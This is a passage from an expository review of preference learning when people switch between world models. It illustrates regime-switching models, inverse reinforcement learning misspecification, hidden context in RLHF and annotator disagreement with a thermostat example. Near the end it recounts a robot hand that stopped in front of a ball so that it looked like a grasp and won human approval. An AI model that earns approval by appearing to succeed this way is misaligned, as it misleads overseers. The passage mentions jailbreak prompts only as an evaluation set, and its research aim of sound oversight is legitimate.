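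Even so, the answer would depend partly on the algorithm. From either Ruth's or Sam's thermostat record, hierarchical inverse Q-learning would infer two goals and the new algorithm would infer two theories, and both could fit equally well. The gas fire could again help to decide between them, because regimes inferred from the thermostat alone should predict how Ruth sets the fire but not how Sam does.

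### Could something else produce the regimes?

A hidden Markov model can only represent change as switches between regimes, so it will divide a gradual change into steps. To test for this, Ashwood and colleagues compared their three-regime model with PsyTrack, a model in which the weights on the same four inputs drift a little on every trial. The three-regime model did better for all 37 mice. They then simulated animals whose weights drifted smoothly, and the two models did about equally well on that data. Slow drift would therefore not be expected to produce the three-regime model's clear advantage in real mice.

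The evidence on goals is weaker. Zhu and colleagues argue that goals change in steps, because their algorithm predicted behaviour better than an earlier one in which rewards vary smoothly. But in their simulation it also did better when both algorithms were limited to a single unchanging goal, so part of its advantage must come from how it solves for rewards. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) keeps the smooth approach. It describes mouse behaviour as a blend of motifs whose weights vary over time, and calculates a changing reward from those weights. Each view may be right some of the time. Hulsey and colleagues found that most changes of regime were abrupt but some were slow, and they could not confidently assign 13% of trials to any regime.

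Learning should usually move behaviour in one direction, so repeated returns to an old regime are evidence against learning as the explanation. Ashwood and colleagues used only mice that had already learned the task, and one typical mouse changed regime more than once in 59% of its sessions. Learning is harder to rule out in reversal tasks, because the animal has to learn again after every reversal. A trial-by-trial model could label the errors at the start of each block as one regime and the later successes as another, even if the animal followed a single learning rule throughout. Le and colleagues reduced this risk by having each regime describe the whole course of learning within a block.

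Fatigue and satiety would also tend to build up over a session. Ashwood and colleagues found no consistent sign of either at the end of sessions in a second group of 15 mice, though they note that the sessions may have been too short to show any. These mice needed to warm up and were rarely engaged in the first 50 trials, but they kept switching long afterwards. The link Mohammadi and colleagues found between rewards and disengagement suggests that satiety explains at least some switches.

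Extra regimes can also make up for something missing from the choice rule. If a householder with one theory of the thermostat likes a hotter room when it is windy, and the observer doesn't record the wind, each windy spell will look like a change of regime.

One check for this problem is to change the choice rule and see whether the same regimes appear. *Diurnal rhythms of choice* did this with rats, using a rule in which evidence builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold. In every rat, the match between these regimes and those from the kind of model Ashwood and colleagues used was better than chance. The regimes don't seem to depend much on the exact form of the rule, but a variable that both rules omitted could still have created them.

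### How many regimes?

Adding regimes always allows a model to fit its training data more closely, so researchers usually choose the number of regimes by testing on data they have set aside. Ashwood and colleagues fitted each model to 80% of a mouse's sessions and tested it on the remaining 20%, rotating until they had tested every session. Zhu and colleagues instead used the *Bayesian information criterion*, $m \ln n - 2 \ln L$, where $m$ is the number of fitted quantities, $n$ is the number of choices, $L$ is the likelihood, and a lower value is better. Going from one thermostat regime to two adds four quantities: another choice probability, two switching probabilities and a starting probability. With 100 evenings, the second regime has to raise $\ln L$ by at least 9.2 to lower the criterion, but an improvement of 0.013 bits per choice would raise $\ln L$ by only 0.9.

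Researchers rarely choose the number of regimes or goals from these measures alone. Predictions for Ashwood and colleagues' mice continued to improve slightly with four and five regimes, but the fourth mostly split the engaged regime into two with slightly different biases, so the researchers kept three. Mohammadi and colleagues preferred four regimes to five because four were easier to interpret. In the reversal task, the criterion supported either two goals or three, and Zhu and colleagues chose three for biological reasons. With the robot arms, PRISM's predictions were still improving at six goals, but Sheng and colleagues reported four because the goals added beyond four captured brief adjustments of the gripper.

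Zhu and colleagues see an advantage in setting the number of regimes by hand, since researchers can then choose how finely to distinguish between goals. This is less useful for counting a householder's theories of the thermostat, because a third regime might reflect a third theory or only the valve theory producing different behaviour on windy evenings.

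## Learning preferences from people who use more than one model

A heating assistant that sets the thermostat for its owner has to infer the owner's preferences from their choices. If it is mistaken about the owner's world model, it will also be mistaken about those preferences. Its designer therefore has a reason to care how many theories of the thermostat the owner holds, even if the only goal is to learn what the owner wants.

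On urgent evenings, Sam uses the valve theory and expects extra speed worth 2 to him from a high setting. Suppose the designer assumes that he holds the feedback theory. If $p$ is Sam's belief and $\hat p$ is the one the designer assumes, then a reward function that fits his choices perfectly is

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} \big[p(s' \mid s,a) - \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\big]\,V(s').$$

The last term adds 2 to the reward for a high setting. The assistant would turn the dial up on urgent evenings even though its model of the furnace is accurate, because Sam appears to enjoy high settings for their own sake.

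### How far a wrong model leads the learner astray

Some mistakes in modelling a person do little harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a wrong guess about how noisy someone's choices are only multiplies the inferred rewards by a constant, which leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate sought the exact conditions under which each standard model of behaviour tolerates an error. They then studied how much harm such errors do in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

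Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. For the discouraging result, they show that for any record of choices from a continuous range of actions, they can construct a person whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to those the learner assumes, but whose true reward differs from the inferred one by a squared error of more than half the largest possible. They measure the error in the learner's model of the person by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of choice probabilities agree and grows as they move apart.

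The construction is contrived. It changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the record, so someone whose record contains a setting of 20.31 degrees would be unusually drawn to 20.31 but not to 20.30. Hong and colleagues rule out such people by requiring the logarithm of each choice probability to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters $\theta$. Roughly, this means that if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't bring vanilla back. The expected squared error is then at most proportional to the error in the model of the person:

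$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average divergence},$$

where $c$ is the smallest curvature.

A person who switches world models can break this condition even if each model satisfies it. For example, a householder might believe on half the evenings that a high setting heats the house faster, and on the other half that it trips a safety switch and heats the house more slowly. Valuing speed more makes them more likely to choose a high setting on the first set of evenings and less likely to on the second. If the two effects are equally strong, the householder chooses a high setting half the time, however much they value speed. The pooled record then contains no information about that value, and the guarantee fails.

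Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that comes from a false transition belief. If $\Delta$ is the largest total difference between the assumed and actual beliefs for any state and action, the average divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\beta)^2}\,\Delta,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With two dial settings, rewards of at most 1 and $\beta = 0.9$, this is $400\Delta$. Even a difference of 0.01 would allow a divergence of 4, which is about as bad as giving a probability of 0.02 to something the person always does. The bound is therefore reassuring only when the learner already has the person's beliefs almost exactly right. The valve and feedback theories are much further apart than that.

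In experiments, the errors grew more slowly than the bounds allow. Simulated people crossed a grid towards a goal of unknown value, while underestimating the chance of slipping sideways or caring too little about the future. Others played Lunar Lander with a false idea of the thrusters' power, or before they had finished learning the game. In each case, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues then collected landings from 10 real people and trained a network to imitate them. The learner's estimate of where the players wanted to land improved as the researchers moved its assumptions from near-perfect play towards the network's behaviour. But the network imitated all 10 people at once, so the test could not show what happens when one person plays by different models at different times.

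### Rough models and overlooked options

Nobody has an exact model of a person, so Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested whether a rough one is useful. They simulated people who planned with altered versions of the Bellman equation. Some were too optimistic, some misjudged their control over chance events, and others looked only a few steps ahead. Treating these people as rational but noisy could give a worse estimate of their preferences than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the learner's initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they never consider a larger one further away. A learner that assumes the person considered both will conclude that they value the small reward nearly as much as the large one. The learner often did much better when it assumed the right kind of mistake, even if it got the severity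 wrong.

A person's mistakes can even make it easier to infer what they want, if the learner understands the mistakes. In one of the simulations, a driver had to merge into traffic, and the learner had to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so after watching them the learner gave the true reward function a probability of about 0.25, no better than a guess. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and watching them raised the typical probability to about 0.5. Similarly, a dial setting shows how badly a person wants quick heat if they use the valve model, but not if they use the feedback model.

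People also make choices without noticing all the options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping catches the eye. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations, such errors usually didn't change what the robot did next, but in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of the truth. A learner may misread someone who plans with a construal in the same way, by treating what they left out as something they rejected.

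Two papers from 2026 relax the usual assumptions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards* proves that if a single, slightly different reward function would explain a mistaken person's behaviour in every environment, the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the person does. Sam doesn't meet this condition, because a liking for high settings would explain how he uses his thermostat but would make him turn up the gas fire more often than he does. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* drops the assumption that a person's way of choosing stays fixed, and studies someone who is still learning the task. That covers a householder who gradually works out what the thermostat does, though not necessarily one who keeps returning to the valve theory.

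### Comparing two answers

Developers of language models mostly learn preferences from comparisons. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers fit a reward model to these choices, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The usual reward model is the softmax rule for two options. If response $a$ has score $\hat u(a)$, people prefer it to $b$ with probability

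$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\{\hat u(b) - \hat u(a)\}}.$$

Small errors in the scores can matter a lot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that training a language model for high scores pushes it towards responses unlike the ones people compared, and the reward model may be badly wrong about those responses.

The formula gives each response one score, regardless of who is judging or what they have in mind. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the data. In its example, a company asks students to rate a chatbot that advises on university admissions. Most of the students are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from poor families, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The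 hidden context is the students' income. A person's active world model can also be hidden context, even if one person makes every comparison.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning ranks options by their *Borda count*, which is the average probability that an option beats the others. Let $p(a,b)$ be the overall share of comparisons in which people prefer $a$ to $b$. With unlimited data and every pair equally common, the best-fitting scores satisfy

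$$\sum_b p(a,b) = \sum_b \frac{1}{1+\exp\{\hat u(b) - \hat u(a)\}},$$

where both sums include $a$ itself, which counts as half a win. The left-hand side is the number of wins an option actually gets, and the right-hand side is the number its score predicts. Since the right-hand side is the same increasing function of $\hat u(a)$ for every option, the option with the most wins gets the highest score.

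### One householder, three settings

To see how this can go wrong, suppose one householder compares three pieces of advice for warming a cold house: set the dial to 20, 25 or 30. In 60% of the comparisons they use the feedback theory and think a higher setting only risks wasting fuel. In the other 40% they use the valve theory and think 20 is too slow and 30 a little extravagant. The values below are invented.

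| Setting | Value under feedback theory | Value under valve theory | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 4 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| 25 | 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The setting of 20 has the highest average value and beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons. But 25 has the highest Borda count, because it always beats 30, so an assistant trained on these comparisons would recommend 25. If the designer had left out 30, which the householder never ranks first, the assistant would recommend 20. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure to pick the head-to-head winner among the known weaknesses of the Borda count. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the Borda count favours options that are widely acceptable over those with deep support.

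The ranking would match the average values if hidden context added independent variation of the same kind to every option, but a switch between theories lowers the value of 20 and raises the value of 25 at the same time. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always tell from comparisons with hidden context which option has the higher average value, because the comparisons show only which option is better and not by how much. If the householder's values under the valve theory were 0, 30 and 20 instead of 4, 6 and 5, every comparison would come out the same, but 25 would have the highest average.

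### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which gives each option a range of possible values instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that the option's value depends on something missing from the data. They summarise this with $r^2$, the share of the variation in value that comes from differences between the options rather than from hidden context.

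They tested the method on a dataset in which some people had judged a chatbot's responses by how helpful they were and others by how harmless. They did not give the algorithm the labels showing which standard applied to each comparison. In one version of the method, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 for the two combined. They then looked at prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model fitted to the combined data gave the harmful answer the higher score for 25% of these prompts. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range of possible scores reduced this to 20% in one version and 13% in another, with only a small loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

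The method would detect that the value of setting the dial to 20 varies a lot, but not that the theory that lowers it also raises the value of 25. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters when choices come in sequences. Suppose three actions are each worth 1 in one context and 0 in the other. The first and third are valuable in the same context, and the second is valuable in the other. Taking the first two gives a total of 1 in either context, but taking the first and third gives 2 in one and 0 in the other. Separate ranges can't distinguish these plans, because every action has the same range, from 0 to 1.

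Their alternative is to learn a set of complete reward functions. The algorithm starts with many random candidates and goes through the recorded preferences in random order, discarding the candidates that disagree with each one. If a preference would eliminate every remaining candidate, the algorithm ignores it. Repeating this with new orders and slightly altered candidates tends to produce reward functions that each satisfy a different group of compatible preferences. For the householder, one reward function might rank 20 first and another might rank 25 first. The set would still not show whether the householder's wants or beliefs had changed.

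### What a disagreement means

The 60:40 split between 20 and 25 could have come from one householder with two theories, but an observer with anonymous comparisons can't be sure. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what such data can reveal. For a given question, they assume that each annotator prefers one response, prefers the other, or has no preference either way. A forced choice makes people with no preference pick at random. Three numbers then describe the answers:

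- the average preference $\mu$, from $-1$ to 1,
- the persistent disagreement $\tau$, which is the variance between annotators in their average answers, and
- the share $\alpha$ of answers that would be abstentions if the form allowed them.

Anonymous forced choices determine only $\mu$. If the answers split 50:50, they could come from people who are all equally unsure, from two camps who always disagree, or from people who have no preference at all:

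| Source of a 50:50 split | Two annotators disagree | One annotator gives different answers when asked twice | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Stable disagreement | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden abstention | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same person twice identifies stable disagreement, because the first two columns always differ by $\tau/2$. Letting people abstain reveals $\alpha$. Saravanan and colleagues prove that an observer needs both methods to tell all three cases apart. An uneven split narrows the possibilities only a little. With a 70:30 split, up to 60% of the answers could still be hidden abstentions.

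They suggest averaging the answers if the disagreement is noise, personalising if it is stable, and asking more questions if many people would abstain. In simulations, 512 anonymous answers, together with small sets of repeats and optional abstentions, were enough to choose the right response reliably. Their proof requires far more data, about 9,000 pairs of repeated answers, to guarantee the right response to a single question with 95% confidence in the cases they simulated. They have not tested the method on real annotators.

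### If the model changes between repeats

The result about repeats assumes that each annotator has a stable type. Suppose instead that every annotator is alike and has two theories, each active half of the time. They always recommend 25 under the valve theory and 20 under the feedback theory. If they change theories between the two askings with probability $a$, they contradict themselves with probability $a$, and the method estimates

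$$\hat\tau = 2\,(0.5 - a) = 1 - 2a.$$

These annotators look like two opposed camps if they are asked twice in the same sitting, when $a$ is close to 0. If they are asked again a month later, $a$ may be close to 0.5, and they look like people answering at random. The suggested response would then change from personalising to averaging, although the annotators had not changed. The estimate is negative if $a$ is above 0.5. Since a variance cannot be negative, a clearly negative estimate would at least show that the assumption of stable types is false.

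An observer could compare $\hat\tau$ within a sitting and after a month to separate lasting differences between people from switching by individuals. In an invented group, a quarter of the annotators always use the valve theory, a quarter always use the feedback theory, and half switch between them. Nobody contradicts themselves within a sitting, so $\hat\tau = 1$. After a month, half of the switchers contradict their earlier answers. They make up 25% of all annotators, and $\hat\tau$ falls to 0.5. The remaining 0.5 reflects disagreement between people, and the drop reflects switching.

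This works only if annotators keep one theory throughout a sitting and have forgotten their answers a month later. People who remember their answers may repeat them to be consistent, and so seem more stable than they are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that annotators sometimes construct a preference only when asked for it, or answer without having one. An annotator may therefore change an answer without having changed theories.

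### Separating goals from expectations

A learner can also include an evaluator's beliefs in its model of their choices. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider people who watch two short clips of a robot and say which they prefer. Suppose a person wants the robot to reach some treasure quickly. In one clip, the robot ends at the left edge of a grid, and in the other it takes a longer path that brings it closer to the treasure. Someone who thinks a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right may prefer the first clip. If the learner assumes this person understands the grid, it will infer that they like the left edge.

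Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip by the rewards it shows plus the value $V$ that the person expects after it ends. The log-odds of preferring clip $h$ to clip $h'$ are

$$\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T) \;-\; \sum_t r(s'_t,a'_t) - V(s'_{T'}).$$

False beliefs about what happens next affect only $V$. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a reward function $r$, together with some $V$, fits all such preferences, then $r$ correctly ranks the person's possible futures. Their main assumption is that people prefer a clip exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it.

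This is consistent with the proof that every world model fits a record of actions. Someone who turns a dial has to predict what will happen, so their choice depends on both what they want and what they expect. If they instead watch a clip of the dial turning and the room warming up, they see the result and have to predict only what comes after the clip.

In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 25-square grid, but one thought the robot could pass through the outer walls. The algorithm recovered their shared goal from either person's choices, though it needed about 15,000 comparisons to do so accurately. It learned faster when both clips ended in the same place, because the two values of $V$ then cancel.

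Clips with the same ending are especially useful for someone who switches between world models. Whichever model is active, it gives both endings the same value, so the person's beliefs don't affect the comparison and the observer doesn't need to know which model is active. A designer could show Sam two evenings that end with the room, dial and furnace in the same state, but where the room warmed up faster and the furnace used more fuel on one of them. His choice should reveal how he trades speed against fuel, whether the evening is calm or urgent.

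### When evaluators misjudge what happened

A person can watch a clip and still misunderstand what it shows. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp on video, and people approved because they believed it was one. A learning algorithm that accounts for this mistaken belief can interpret their approval as approval of grasping.

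Lang and Forré describe each episode by a list of features, such as how long a house was warm and how much fuel it burned. A person has a weight for each feature and rates an episode by multiplying the weights by the amounts they *believe* were present. The learner has to find the weights and apply them to the true amounts.

Suppose that a house was warm for four hours on one evening and three on another, and burned two units of fuel each time. The householder values an hour of warmth at 1 and a unit of fuel at −1. The dial stood at 30 on the first evening and 20 on the second, so a valve user believes that the furnace burned three units and then one. They rate the evenings $4 - 3 = 1$ and $3 - 1 = 2$. A learner who assumes that the householder knows the true amounts has to solve

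$$4w + 2f = 1, \qquad 3w + 2f = 2,$$

where $w$ is the weight on warmth and $f$ the weight on fuel. The solution is $w = -1$ and $f = 2.5$, which describes someone who hates being warm and loves burning fuel. Using the believed amounts gives

$$4w + 3f = 1, \qquad 3w + f = 2,$$

and the correct answers, 1 and −1.

This works because the householder believes the two evenings differed enough. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that a person's ratings determine the true value of every possible episode if each episode's features are a weighted sum of the features the person believes the rated episodes had. Otherwise, some ambiguity can remain.

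The method also needs to use the beliefs the person held when they gave each rating. If the householder returned to the feedback theory before the second evening and judged that evening's fuel use correctly, they would rate the evening $3 - 2 = 1$. A learner that still assumed the valve theory would infer weights of 0.4 for warmth and −0.2 for fuel, which would make an hour of warmth worth two units of fuel instead of one. Lang and Forré's framework gives each observation a single set of believed features, so the designer would have to record which theory the person was using as part of what the person observed.

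Nobody can list all the features a person uses, so Lang and Forré look for a larger model that can represent the person's features and beliefs without identifying them exactly. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model, but have not tried this.

### Which preference should the assistant act on?

Even a designer who knew both of the householder's theories would have to decide what to do when the theories conflict. Ordinary preference learning makes this decision by default. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out, every method of fitting preferences includes a rule for combining them, whether or not anyone chose it. For the householder with three settings, the result is a recommendation of 25.

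Another approach is to correct the belief and keep the reward. Marklund and Van Roy's method suits this approach because it learns what a person wants separately from what they expect. A chess player may often prefer positions where they have captured the opponent's queen, but only because they expect this to help them win. An assistant with better judgement should pursue the win. Likewise, a heating assistant that knows how the furnace works should choose 20, even when its owner would have chosen 25.

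Alternatively, the assistant could keep preferences relative to context, and follow whichever theory is active. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' set of reward functions would allow this if the assistant could tell which one applied. If the feedback theory is true and the householder wants the same things throughout, the values in the earlier table give these averages:

| What the assistant does | Value given how the furnace works | Value as the householder sees it at the time |
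|---|---|---|
| Always chooses 20 | 10 | 7.6 |
| Follows the active theory | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Always chooses 25 | 4 | 4.8 |

Correcting the belief gets the householder more of what they want, while following the active theory leaves them happier with each decision at the time the assistant makes it. The default rule does worst by both standards.

The case for correcting beliefs is weaker when the assistant's own model may be wrong. An assistant with a textbook model of the furnace might "correct" a householder who sensibly turns the thermostat up high for comfort, as in Kempton's example of someone coming in from the cold. In other cases there is no false belief to correct. The people who judged chatbot responses by helpfulness and those who judged them by harmlessness applied different standards.

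The assistant could also ask the householder. Saravanan and colleagues recommend asking when many people would abstain. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) and *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) both concern targeted questions that help a learner fill in or repair a reward function. But a question can change which theory is active, as Kempton's interview did with Bill. The householder may also answer a question like "Should I set the dial to 25?" from whatever theory they have in mind.

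Asking about outcomes avoids some of this. The assistant could ask whether warming the house twenty minutes sooner would be worth an extra unit of fuel, which a person can answer without having any theory of how the thermostat works. If the householder gives the same answer when calm and when shivering, the assistant can use it with its own model of the furnace. If they say no when calm and yes when shivering, their preference has changed as well as their model, and the assistant still has to choose which answer to follow.
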